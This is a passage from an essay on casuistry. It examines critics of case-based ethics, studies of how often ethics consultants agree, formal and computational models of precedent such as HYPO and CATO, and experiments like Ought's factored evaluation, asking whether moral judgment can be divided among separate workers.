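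Beauchamp makes the related complaint that if a bad analogy leads to the wrong verdict in an early case, later cases can follow it, and casuists have no clear method for preventing this. He thinks this weakness ruined casuistry in Pascal's century and will ruin it again unless casuists adopt more stable principles.

Arras doubts that principles would reliably correct bad judgments about cases, because people largely derive principles from those same judgments. The ancient Greeks found slavery natural, so principles based on their judgments might well have permitted it. His point seems right, but a principle drawn from one set of cases can still expose a bad verdict in another. Someone who had learned to value consent by thinking about medical experiments could use that principle to criticise how a hospital treats its tuberculosis patients.

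Other critics doubted that casuistry could work among people who don't share a moral outlook. Kevin Wildes argued in 1993 that Jonsen and Toulmin were trying to revive a practice that had depended on the Roman Catholic confessional, where priest and penitent shared values and accepted the Church's authority. Patients and doctors in a modern hospital often share neither values nor a moral authority. Tom Tomlinson concluded in 1994 that casuistry achieves much less than its supporters suppose and has some of the same weaknesses as the methods they want to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares casuistry to an engine that needs a steering wheel. Principles can supply the direction, but so can a shared moral outlook that people may not notice they are using.

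If paradigms get their authority from agreement, it matters who has to agree. Arras imagines a 17-year-old Latina with HIV who wants a child despite what was then a 30 per cent risk of infecting it. He asks whether her choice is responsible by her own community's standards, whether it is responsible by "ours", and what to do if the answers differ. He expects that closer attention to particular communities will often break up a consensus.

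A supervisor who recruited all her workers from one background might mistake an assumption common to that background for wider moral agreement. Workers from several backgrounds would be more likely to disagree and so expose the assumption.

### Comparing a case with more than one paradigm

The bioethicist Carson Strong defended casuistry against five objections. Critics had said that it requires a uniformity of moral views that modern societies lack, can't produce consensus on controversial issues, and gives no way to criticise people's intuitions about cases. They also said that casuists reach different conclusions when they start from different paradigms, and that they can't explain the grounds for their conclusions.

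Strong thought that only one of these five objections succeeded against Jonsen's version of the method, in which the casuist compares a case with a single paradigm and a line of other cases. In Strong's own version, which he drew from experience with clinical cases, the casuist compares the case with two or more paradigms. He held that all five objections fail against this version. The one he thought succeeded against Jonsen's is presumably the objection about starting from different paradigms, since that is the one a second paradigm would most directly answer.

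A casuist has fairly good answers to the other four. The National Commission suggests that people with different outlooks can still share verdicts on many cases. A method may be sound even if its users still disagree, and listing the competing principles didn't settle the question of the pregnant Witnesses either. Casuists can explain a verdict by citing the differences that decided it, such as Pamela Hamilton's prospect of pain relief. They can also criticise an intuition by finding a similar case in which people judge differently, as Marius did when he asked his mother about a family in Oslo. This last answer is the weakest because it fails when a whole society's intuitions are consistently wrong.

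Ectopic pregnancy shows how much the choice of paradigm can matter. The embryo usually lodges in a fallopian tube, and the woman may die unless surgeons remove it. Miller describes how Henry Davis, a moral theologian writing in 1938, considered whether surgeons were permitted to remove the tube. The operation resembled crushing the skull of a child during birth to save the mother, which Davis's tradition forbade. But it also resembled removing a cancerous womb from a pregnant woman, which the tradition allowed because the surgeon foresees the death of the fetus but does not intend it. Anyone who considered only one paradigm would have reached a verdict almost immediately. Davis considered both, took advice from doctors who knew the condition, and decided that the operation was more like removing the womb.

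Strong's version makes this kind of comparison routine. In Pamela's case, the Labrenz transfusion favours treatment and the imagined relapse favours refusal, so a casuist who wants a particular verdict can't simply leave out the paradigm against it. But someone still has to choose the two paradigms, and replacing the relapse with *Saikewicz* could change the result.

A case can also be closer to one paradigm than another but far from both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, casuists therefore ask whether the better match is close enough to give them confidence in the verdict. A supervisor could give one worker short descriptions of the case and two paradigms, then ask which paradigm is closer and whether it is close enough. That would be a reasonably small task. Choosing the paradigms would be harder to delegate, because whoever chooses them has to know which options are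 available. If the only paradigms in Dubler's case had been "continue aggressive care" and "withdraw it", a careful worker could have placed the patient between them and never thought of hospice care.

### How often people agree about the same case

If the choice of paradigm and description matters as much as the critics think, ethicists who judge the same patient separately should often disagree. One way to test this is to give them all the same written case, so that differences in their recommendations can't come from the description. Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking did this in a 1993 survey about patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness. Fox, Daskal and Stocking returned to the question in *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (2007).

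Opinions about such patients can vary widely in other groups too. *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making* (2023) cites a study of European health professionals in which 66 per cent agreed with withdrawing treatment from patients in a vegetative state. If the rest disagreed, two professionals picked at random would give the same answer only about 55 per cent of the time. Only 28 per cent agreed with withdrawal for patients in a minimally conscious state, who show some awareness. A worker who reads "unresponsive" in a summary may therefore answer very differently from one who reads "barely responsive".

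The answers also depended on whether respondents were asked about themselves or about patients. Of the same professionals, 82 per cent would not have wanted to be kept alive in a vegetative state, while 66 per cent agreed with withdrawing treatment from patients. In an online survey of lay people from 32 countries, participants likewise accepted withdrawal more often when they imagined themselves as the patient. The wording of a question can therefore affect the verdict even when the medical facts stay the same.

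*Attitudes and behaviors of Japanese physicians concerning withholding and withdrawal* (2007) also found that doctors disagreed about particular treatments in the same written scenarios. The doctors chose to answer an internet survey, so they may not be typical of doctors in Japan. None of these surveys shows how well casuistry works, because the respondents were not ethics consultants and nobody asked them to compare the patient with a paradigm case.

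Actual consultations seem to produce more agreement. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* (2021) reports that everyone involved reached a consensus in 21 of 27 consultations. The recommendation was to carry out or continue treatment in 13 of these and to limit it in seven, while the remaining consultation considered what to do under different prognoses. But the participants in each consultation had discussed the patient together. No second team considered the same patient independently, so the figure can't show whether another team would have made the same recommendation.

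Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021), in *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, complain of "an astonishing lack of evidence in the whole field", and say it isn't even clear how often clinical ethics consultations end in a recommendation. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a 2022 review, does include a study of their effects on hospital care. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those who had a consultation spent fewer days in intensive care and on ventilators. That may well be a good result, but a mistaken recommendation to stop treatment would also reduce those days.

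*Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* (2021) reports a survey at one US medical centre, where doctors gave the ethics consultation service a median score of 71 out of 100 for effectiveness and nurses gave it 61. Some of those who wouldn't request another consultation said the quality of the consultants or their recommendations varied. This is only weak evidence that different consultants would give different advice on the same case, since each may have handled different cases.

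### What the smaller comparisons inherit

In the design for Pamela's case, describing the case and choosing the paradigms take only two of the 51 calls, but the other 49 use the results. If someone else had written the description or picked the paradigms, the verdict might have been different even with every later worker answering correctly.

An experiment could measure how much the verdict depends on who describes the case. Kuehlmeyer, Palmour and colleagues (2014), in *Physicians’ attitudes toward medical and ethical challenges for patients*, gave specialist doctors in Germany and Canada the same case description to compare attitudes between the countries. A test of divided casuistry would instead keep the workers as similar as possible and vary the description. Several people would each read the full file on the man with tuberculosis, write a paragraph describing the case and choose the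 paradigms. A separate team of workers would then make the small comparisons for each version. If the workers agreed within each team but the teams reached different verdicts, most of the moral judgment would have come from the people who had read the full file.

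## Formal models and computer programs that compare cases

A computer program can compare two cases only after somebody has rewritten them in a form it can process. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have mostly done this by describing each case as a set of factors, each of which favours one side. For example, "the treatment would relieve pain" favours treatment. The rule for getting from old verdicts to a new one then takes only a line or two to state, so one can work out exactly which parts of the comparison separate workers could do.

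### The result model and the reason model

John Horty, whose default rules could reproduce Dancy's example of the stolen book, also modelled how past decisions constrain judges. Liu, Lorini and colleagues restate his two main models compactly in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (2022). A decided case consists of the set $s$ of factors present, the side $x$ that won, and the court's reason $X$. The factors in $s$ that favour the winner form the set $s^{+}$, and those that favour the loser form $s^{-}$. The reason $X$ is some or all of the factors in $s^{+}$. A new case has a set of factors $t$, in which $t^{+}$ contains the factors that favour the side that won the decided case and $t^{-}$ contains those that favour the side that lost it.

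In the result model, the precedent binds the new case if

$$s^{+}\subseteq t^{+}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t^{-}\subseteq s^{-}.$$

In the formal version of a fortiori reasoning, a precedent decides a new case only if the new case has every factor that favoured the precedent's winner and no factor favouring the loser that the precedent lacked.

The reason model also uses the court's explanation. By deciding as it did, the court ranked its reason above all the loser's factors together, so the precedent binds if

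$$X\subseteq t^{+}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t^{-}\subseteq s^{-}.$$

The winner's other factors no longer matter. If the court's reason includes every factor for the winner, the two models give the same answer.

Suppose a court has ordered treatment for a sick child. Two factors favoured treatment: she would die without it ($p_1$), and it would relieve her pain ($p_2$). The severe side effects ($d_1$) favoured letting her parents refuse. The court gave $p_1$ alone as its reason. Another child will now die without a treatment that has severe side effects, but nobody expects it to relieve his pain.

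| Case | Factors for treatment | Factors for refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | $p_1$, $p_2$ | $d_1$ | Treat, because of $p_1$ |
| New case | $p_1$ | $d_1$ | Not yet decided |

In the result model, the precedent doesn't bind, because the new case lacks $p_2$. Perhaps the side effects were outweighed only because treatment would both save the girl and relieve her pain. In the reason model, the precedent binds because the court held that $p_1$ was enough to outweigh $d_1$, and the new case has $p_1$ with only $d_1$ against it.

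The boy's case looks a lot like the imagined relapse, in which most people would let the parents refuse. A court that leaves a relevant factor out of its reason can therefore force treatment on a child who should have been spared it. The judges in Pamela Hamilton's case also relied on her pain, and if their reason includes it, their decision doesn't bind the boy's case. A supervisor could also add a factor favoring refusal, "the treatment is very unlikely to work", which the precedent lacked. Both solutions require someone to notice how the girl's case differed from the boy's.

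### Checking one precedent at a time

A worker can check whether a precedent binds using only the precedent and the new case's list of factors. Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, identified simple tests that use just the relevant differences between the two cases. A supervisor could therefore give a hundred precedents to a hundred workers, none of whom would need to know what the others had found. Combining their results is also simple, because one binding precedent is enough to settle the verdict. This part of the comparison therefore passes all three tests of decomposability.

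A rule like this would be unreliable if the workers made mistakes. If each of the hundred workers had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that her precedent binds, the chance of at least one false report would be $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. An ordinary program can compare two lists of factors without error, but the risk returns if the workers also have to decide which factors each case has.

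One precedent can settle thousands of possible cases. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) describes in detail the trade-secrets program CATO, which uses 26 factors, thirteen for each side. Suppose a precedent has two factors on each side. In the result model, it binds any new case that has both of the winner's factors and no factors for the loser beyond the original two. The new case may also have any of the winner's other eleven factors and may lack either or both of the loser's two, so the precedent binds $2^{11}\times 2^{2}$, or 8,192, possible cases. If the court's reason was a single factor, the reason model requires only that one of the winner's factors, which doubles the number to 16,384.

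But 26 factors allow $2^{26}$ combinations, or about 67 million, so a small library will often contain no binding precedent. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a defendant bribed an employee to get a secret that anyone could have worked out by taking the product apart. Neither of the two precedents in their library establishes which of these facts outweighs the other, so a judge may decide either way. Someone then has to use ordinary judgment, presumably with the whole case in view, and the decision joins the library.

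These new decisions are harder to assign in parallel. Two workers could receive cases with identical factors on the same afternoon and decide them in opposite ways, and each decision would be consistent with that morning's library. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, treat legal decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, so that none binds another, because a court can't follow a ruling it has had no chance to read. Workers at the same level of an amplification tree also decide without seeing each other's decisions.

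### When precedents conflict

The rule that one binding precedent is enough resembles probabilism, under which a merchant needed the support of only one reputable theologian. The rule would be just as lenient if the library usually contained binding precedents for both sides. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) shows how this can happen in a trade secret dispute.

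| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took security measures | Product reveals the secret; plaintiff told outsiders | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Took security measures; defendant deceived him | Product reveals the secret | Defendant |
| 3 | Took security measures; defendant deceived him | Product reveals the secret; plaintiff told outsiders | Not yet decided |

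Case 3 is stronger for the plaintiff than Case 1, because the defendant also used deception. But it is stronger for the defendant than Case 2, because the plaintiff also told outsiders. In the result model, both precedents bind and require opposite verdicts.

The mistake happened earlier, though, in Case 2. That case was already stronger for the plaintiff than Case 1, so the plaintiff should have won it. Di Florio and colleagues (2024) prove that, in the result model, two precedents that require opposite outcomes in a new case must already be inconsistent with each other. A supervisor can therefore find every possible conflict in advance by checking the library's cases in pairs, and separate workers can do those checks too.

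After finding that two precedents conflict, one still has to decide which to follow. English courts generally follow the more recent decision of the higher court. They disregard a precedent that a court with the power to do so has overruled, or one decided in ignorance of a binding authority. Casuists have no supreme court to rank their paradigms. A hospital could prefer its more recent decisions on the ground that its staff learn from experience, but the more recent decision may be the mistaken one, as it probably was in Case 2.

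In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto generalises the reason model to cover inconsistent case bases and finds that it still gives sensible results. That should make one bad verdict less damaging, but someone still has to identify it.

### When a factor changes sides

All these models assume that a factor always favours the same side. Liu and colleagues formalise this as the condition that adding factors for the winning side, or removing factors for the other, can't change the outcome. Under holism about reasons, however, a factor can favour different sides in different cases. If this is true of the factors in the library, the test for a binding precedent can give the wrong result without anyone noticing.

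Suppose Ben, who is sober, asks Ana for his keys on a freezing night because his coat is in the car. Ana is holding a baby who has just fallen asleep, and everyone agrees that Ben can wait twenty minutes. The next week the same thing happens, except that Ben is drunk and has a taxi coming to take him home. In Ana's library, "the owner is drunk" is a factor for keeping the keys, because her earlier cases were about drunk people who wanted to drive.

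The program now compares the two nights. The new case includes the sleeping baby, as the precedent did. Ben's being drunk is an additional factor for making him wait, and there is no additional factor for handing over the keys. So in either model the precedent binds, and Ben waits in the cold. This verdict is wrong because a drunk man is more likely to come to harm without his coat than a sober one. The program gives no warning, because under its rule this is an unusually easy case.

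A supervisor can repair the library with compound factors. She replaces the factor "drunk" with "drunk and wants to drive", which favours keeping the keys, and "drunk and needs his coat", which favours handing them over. The new case then has a factor for handing over the keys that the precedent lacked, so the precedent no longer binds.

This works well if drunkenness is the only feature that changes which side it favors, and if it does so only because of what the owner wants. But if the effect of any feature could depend on all the others, no compound of two or three features is reliable. With $n$ features, the supervisor may need a separate compound factor for each of the $2^{n}$ combinations, or about 67 million for a library with CATO's 26 features.

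At that extreme, each case has exactly one factor, which describes it completely. A precedent that used to bind 8,192 cases now binds only cases identical to itself. Workers can still check the precedents separately, but doing so is of little use because the library is now a list of verdicts that can't be used to decide any case not already on it.

Real moral cases probably fall well short of this. If Guarini is right that features such as killing make a fairly regular contribution, a modest number of compound factors might be enough. But the supervisor has to know which ones to add, and she would probably not learn that drunkenness can count for either side until somebody looked at Ben's whole case and saw that the program's verdict was absurd.

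### Intermediate factors

Lawyers usually get from the facts to the verdict through intermediate questions. In a trade-secrets case, they ask whether the information was a secret and whether the defendant misused it, and they divide each of those questions further. CATO represents this as a hierarchy, with basic factors such as bribery at the bottom, more abstract factors such as the use of improper means above them, and the issues in the case at the top.

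Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, extended the reason model so that precedents can bind at each step of a hierarchy of factors. Suppose a defendant got a plaintiff's secret by deception, which is an improper means, and the plaintiff won because the court thought this outweighed the fact that the plaintiff had told outsiders. In a new case, the plaintiff also told outsiders, but the defendant bribed an employee. If the program compares only basic factors, the precedent doesn't bind, because bribery isn't deception. But if another court has held that bribery is an improper means, the two precedents together decide the new case. Bribery establishes improper means, and improper means outweigh telling outsiders.

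Conversely, the basic factors can bind a case that the hierarchy leaves open. A supervisor who adds intermediate factors may therefore change some verdicts. She could avoid this by using the hierarchy only to explain verdicts that the basic factors had already settled, but then it would help her much less in dividing the work.

Bench-Capon arranged CATO's factors in a hierarchy in which each question depends directly on at most five others. Five yes-or-no answers have 32 combinations, so at most 32 precedents would settle any one question. He estimates that fewer than 150 would settle the whole hierarchy, although 67 million cases are possible.

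Workers also need to consider less of each precedent. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a man won protection for his recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade, a drink, even though the defendants argued that others could easily duplicate it. The defendants had breached a confidence. If a later defendant has bribed someone instead, a worker who is deciding only whether the information was valuable can still rely on *Mason*, because how a defendant got the information doesn't affect its value.

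A hierarchy could even help with Pamela's pain relief, whose importance was hard for an isolated worker to see. A supervisor could add an intermediate factor, "refusal would spare the child suffering", and ask a worker whether it applies. The worker would need to know how sick the treatment would make Pamela and how painful her death would be without it, which is much less than the whole file. Another worker could then use the first worker's answer without knowing anything about the pain.

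This helps with the question that seemed hardest to divide. But someone has to think of the intermediate factor first, most likely a person who has already seen why pain relief mattered. Once the factor is in the hierarchy, the next child's case is easier to divide.

Bench-Capon's estimate also assumes a mature area of law in which judges have settled how the factors at each step rank against one another. Early on, he writes, there would be too few precedents, and somebody would have to balance the factors. It is also not obvious whether judges should weigh a few broad questions or many basic factors, and he leaves the effect of that choice for others to study.

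### HYPO and CATO

The programs are older than most of the formal models. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley began work on HYPO in the early 1980s, and it became the first legal program to reason from actual precedents. Its name comes from the hypothetical cases that law professors and judges use to test an argument. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, describe how it worked. HYPO analysed a new trade-secrets case, retrieved the relevant precedents and sorted them by how closely they matched. It then chose the best precedents for each side and produced a three-part argument consisting of a point, a counterpoint and a rebuttal. Finally, it varied the facts to look for weaknesses in each side's argument.

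HYPO used dimensions, which are features that can vary in strength. For example, the more people a company has told about its secret, the weaker its claim. Ten of the program's thirteen dimensions could take only two values, so the later change to simple factors lost less detail than it might seem.

CATO, which Ashley developed with his student Vincent Aleven in the 1990s, taught law students to argue from cases. Bench-Capon illustrates this style of argument with three short cases. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee. The plaintiff had taken security measures, but he had also told outsiders, and people could work out the secret from the product.

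The plaintiff begins by citing a case won by another plaintiff who had also taken security measures and told outsiders the secret. The defendant answers that the defendant in that first case had used deception, and that nobody could have worked out the secret in that case from the product. The defendant also cites a second case, in which a defendant won despite bribing someone. The plaintiff replies that bribery is as bad as deception, that the secret in the first case was also available elsewhere, and that the plaintiff in the second case had taken no security measures.

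The claim that bribery is as bad as deception plays down a distinction between cases. CATO allowed this only if both factors came under the same heading in its hierarchy, in this example the use of improper means. The closer the shared heading was to the two factors, the more persuasive the reply. A student who wanted to stress a difference could also use the hierarchy to find a legal reason why it mattered. CATO could therefore describe the same cases differently depending on which side it was arguing for.

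A program that can find a respectable reason for or against any distinction is useful for training advocates, who have to argue for whoever hires them. It is a little alarming for a casuist, because finding respectable reasons for convenient distinctions is what gave casuistry a bad name, and the program automates that practice without offering any protection against it.

Bench-Capon makes a similar complaint about a later system that produced every reply its rules allowed. One reply was that the lack of deception didn't matter because the secret in the earlier case had been available elsewhere, though the two facts are unrelated. The system listed good and bad replies together, and the user had to know enough about trade secrets to tell them apart. Grouping the factors by issue removed many of the silly replies, because a worker considering only whether the defendant used improper means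 never sees the facts about where else the secret was available.

Aleven and Ashley found in a controlled experiment that CATO taught students the basic skills of arguing from cases as well as an accomplished human instructor did. This is good evidence that CATO's hierarchy captured something lawyers recognise as argument, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use it to reach the right verdict. Researchers have since used the hierarchy to test language models.

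Some of the other programs came closer to dividing a judgment. Ashley and another student, Stefanie Brüninghaus, built issue-based prediction, or IBP, which divided a case into issues and predicted a winner for each. It tested each prediction by trying to explain away the precedents that went against it. It then used strict logical rules to combine the predictions into a forecast for the whole case, and needed comparison with precedents only within each issue. Karl Branting evaluated a program called GREBE by having a legal expert grade its analyses and those of law students without knowing which were which, and the program's analyses compared favourably. Blind grading would suit divided casuistry too, since an ethicist could grade verdicts without knowing whether a committee or a hundred separate workers had produced them.

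### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Two programs applied these methods to ethics. Truth-Teller, which Ashley and Bruce McLaren described in 1995, explained how two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth were alike and how they differed. The researchers chose the pairs arbitrarily rather than to make the program look good. Rissland and colleagues describe its explanations as comparable to those of undergraduates.

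Comparing two dilemmas is a small task, close to the fourth step of the design for Pamela's case, in which a worker lists the similarities and differences between two cases. Truth-Teller is some evidence that this step doesn't need much wisdom once the features and the reasons attached to them are available. But matching undergraduates at explaining comparisons is a modest achievement, and it doesn't show that the program could find the right answer to each dilemma.

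McLaren's SIROCCO (2003) accepted problems in engineering ethics and retrieved past cases and ethical principles that might help the user, but left the verdict to her. McLaren evaluated the program by comparing its results with and without its knowledge of past cases, and found that past decisions helped give content to general principles. A principle such as "engineers should put public safety first" doesn't tell an engineer much until she has seen how people applied it to particular bridges and boilers.

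This is one of the few experiments on case-based ethics that isolates what the cases contribute. It supports the casuists' claim that principles need cases, but gives little support to casuists who hope to do without principles, because SIROCCO retrieved both. The experiment measured what the program retrieved, which corresponds to the second step of the design for Pamela's case. It did not test whether the program would help users reach better verdicts.

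Ashley helped build HYPO, CATO and Truth-Teller, so his survey with Rissland and Branting is partly the makers' account of their own work. All these programs predate modern language models, which can write a more fluent comparison of two dilemmas in seconds. The programs are still interesting mainly because their designers had to write down every step, so anyone can inspect them and see where the moral knowledge came from, which is much harder with a language model.

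### Machine ethics from one decision at a time

Horty and Ilaria Canavotto, working with Eric Pacuit, have proposed using the reason model to teach machines ethics. Canavotto summarizes the idea in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), a report on a seminar held that year. People would decide particular cases, and the machine would build up its norms from those decisions, as common-law courts build up the law. Engineers wouldn't have to write a complete moral code in advance.

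One possible application is a robot childminder. A parent might decide that a child with a fever should stay at home despite a promised trip to the park. That decision ranks the fever above the promise. The next time the same factors come up, the robot has to keep the child at home unless there is another reason to go out. If the child needs to see a doctor, for example, the precedent doesn't bind the robot, which could ask the parent and add the answer to the library.

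This approach is attractive because nobody has to foresee every situation. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argued that courts are best understood as ranking reasons for society through a procedure that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". Canavotto used almost the same words for the proposal about machines, and did so again in a 2023 talk, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, which also covered some of the open questions. Horty has since developed his account of precedent into a book (Horty 2025).

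The proposal is "distributed" in a different sense from factored cognition. Each of Horty's courts decides a whole case, and the courts share the job of ranking reasons for everyone. By contrast, a worker in an amplification tree sees only part of a case. The parent who decides about the fever knows the child, has seen the thermometer and can hear how disappointed she is about the park. If practical wisdom requires all of that knowledge, the parent can use it, and the library needs to store only the resulting ranking.

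This may be the most promising way to combine casuistry with small tasks. People who know a whole case make the difficult judgments, and workers or programs then apply the results to cases that are at least as strong. The system would send any new case that no precedent binds to someone who can see all of it. The amount of work saved would depend on how often this happened, which would probably be very often at first and less often as the library of precedents grew.

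The proposal still depends on each factor always favoring the same side. If the child has a mild fever on a warm spring day and the house has no heating, the fever might be a reason to take her out into the sun. A robot that always treats fever as a reason to stay indoors would keep her inside, and because it had found a binding precedent, it wouldn't ask.

### What people supplied by hand

In the formal models and the early programs, people had to list the factors, specify which side each one favours, and describe each case in terms of those factors. WWTF, a Viennese research fund, supports a project on norms for AI led by Horty and two colleagues. The fund describes acquiring norms and representing them in a form machines can use as a central open problem.

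CATO's designers based their factors largely on the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that already listed considerations for judges to take into account. This gave them a considerable advantage over anyone attempting the same in medical ethics, which has nothing quite like it. A nurse can use the four topics of clinical ethics to decide where to look, but a heading such as "quality of life" isn't a factor, because it doesn't favour either side until somebody fills in the details of the case.

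Even lawyers have to use judgment to decide whether a factor is present. The *Restatement*'s criteria include the extent to which outsiders know the information and how difficult it would be to duplicate. CATO divided these matters of degree into separate factors. One factor counts moderately against a company that told some outsiders, and a much stronger one applies if the information became public. Good security measures are a factor for the plaintiff, terrible ones are a factor for the defendant, and neither factor applies to measures in between. Someone has to decide where to draw these lines, as with Pamela's chance of remission.

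People can also adjust the coding until it produces the verdict they expect. Bench-Capon placed security measures under two issues, whether the company kept its secret and whether the information was valuable. The second placement is slightly odd, since protecting information doesn't make it valuable. He chose it because it seemed to fit the decision about Lynchburg Lemonade, and because without it his model had no factor to weigh against the ease of copying a product. This is a reasonable way to build a model of the law, but it means that the model's agreement with the decision is not independent evidence that the model is right. He also warns that the factors he assigned to real cases are his own analysis, for illustration only, and that nobody should rely on them in court.

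Machines can now do some of this coding. Brüninghaus and Ashley's program SMILE learned to find factors in written descriptions of cases and passed them to IBP, which predicted the outcome. Bench-Capon mentions a later machine-learning project that had more than 15,000 cases to learn from. Separate workers could presumably find the factors too, with each worker checking one, as in the design for Pamela's case.

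Choosing the list of factors is harder to automate or divide, because a feature that two cases share may turn out not to matter. Araszkiewicz (2024), in *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation*, sets out the questions that lawyers typically ask when somebody cites an earlier case. They ask whether the shared feature is relevant before they ask how the cases differ. The question of relevance doesn't arise in Horty's models, because whoever wrote the list of factors has already answered it for each one.

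The list can also omit something that matters, such as the cold room of the man with tuberculosis in the Bronx. If the list didn't include the cold room, a program using it could correctly report that a precedent about a reckless carrier binds his case, and the hospital would lock him in before anyone had considered giving him a blanket.

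## Experiments with people

Unlike a program, a person who sees enough of a case can notice a fact that isn't on any list of factors. Psychologists and legal scholars have measured how people compare things, weigh arguments and follow precedents. Ought tested what happens when each person sees only a fragment of the material.

### Ought's film reviews

Ought used reviews by the American critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then used smaller claims and short quotations to build the best available argument for the claim, even if the claim was false. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

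The participants who judged these arguments had not read the reviews. A judge saw only the claim at depth 0, and at depth 1 she also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, an argument had about four steps on average, and each judge saw only one. This might be a smaller claim with its quotations, or the main claim with the smaller claims, which she had to assume were true. Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analysed 49 arguments, though its counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51.

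| Depth | What a judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Judges with one step each did better than the 0.51 they would have scored by rejecting every claim, but not by much. Depths 1 and 2 differed by only one right answer, and Ought says its results don't show whether that difference is real.

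These figures also overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data. At depth 2, the chosen rule took nearly the lowest rating for each step and rejected the argument if that rating was below 23 per cent for any step. When Ought used the median rating and a threshold of 75 per cent instead, accuracy fell to 0.55.

The best rule was to follow the most sceptical judge. The judges disagreed widely, and they tended to believe what they read. Their average rating was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the claim was false. If workers comparing moral cases are equally trusting, a majority vote could overrule the one worker who notices an important distinction. But following the most sceptical judge also meant rejecting 14 of the 24 true claims.

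Ought also examined the mistakes made under a more ordinary setting, in which nine false claims were accepted and twelve true ones rejected. One of the false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers. Ebert meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review. The rebuttal could contain only about 200 characters, while a whole review might have 5,000. In the general pattern Ought describes, a false claim is more than 60 per cent likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10 per cent likely given the full review as well.

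A slightly longer quotation would have fixed some of these mistakes, just as a few extra words would correct the summary that says Pamela Hamilton "does not want treatment" when only her father had said so. Mistakes are harder to fix when the correcting information is scattered through the document, because adding it all to a worker's extract would mean sending most of the text.

In eight of the nine false claims that got through, the judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. For example, one critic was excited in his review that a film was spreading despite a ban in China. The false claim was that he was glad its political statement was spreading, when he was actually glad about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut the claim only by quoting, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. A worker comparing cases would have similar difficulty with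 a fact that nobody recorded.

Some true claims failed because their support was spread across a whole paragraph. One review describes a film about Ruth, a decent woman who deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph clearly favours the film, but no single sentence is strong evidence of its quality. The case of the man with tuberculosis in the Bronx is a close moral parallel, because each lapse in his care may look minor by itself, but together they suggest that the hospital mistreated him.

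Ought thought that larger arguments would help with such paragraphs, but it tested none deeper than two levels, so the experiment can't show whether the difficulty would shrink or grow. There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to casuistry. The judges had to work out what a critic had written, which usually has a right answer, and did not have to decide what anyone ought to do. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and were told to pick ones that suited a small argument, which may have made the task easier than a typical one. Some participants also judged more than one step of the same argument.

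Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, the only commenter, later wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about.

### Tversky's contrast model

In Ought's experiment, people evaluated arguments. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied the comparison of two things directly, and his model makes comparison look very easy to divide. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each thing as a set of features. If $a$ has the features $A$ and $b$ has the features $B$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

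$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

Here $A\cap B$ contains the features they share, $A-B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nonnegative weights. Shared features increase similarity and unshared ones reduce it. In the simplest version, the salience of a set is the sum of the saliences of its features.

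This rule is well suited to recombining divided work, because a separate worker could check each feature and a program could compute the sum. One of Tversky's experiments divided the work in roughly this way. Forty participants listed the features of 12 vehicles, such as a bus, a raft and a sled, with 70 seconds for each and without comparing them. A separate group of 48 rated how similar the vehicles were in pairs. Tversky predicted the ratings from the lists, giving more weight to features that more people had mentioned, and his predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

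The difficulty is in $f$. Suppose only three features matter when comparing Pamela's case with its paradigms: the parents object on religious grounds, the child has cancer, and the treatment is harsh. Pamela's case has all three. The Labrenz transfusion has only the religious objection, and the imagined relapse has only the cancer and the harsh treatment. Let $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=\beta=\tfrac12$. If every feature has a salience of 1, Pamela's case has a similarity of 1.5 to the relapse and 0 to the transfusion. If the religious objection instead has a salience of 4, the similarities become 0 and 3, and the transfusion becomes the closest paradigm. Both calculations are correct, so the verdict depends on whoever sets the salience.

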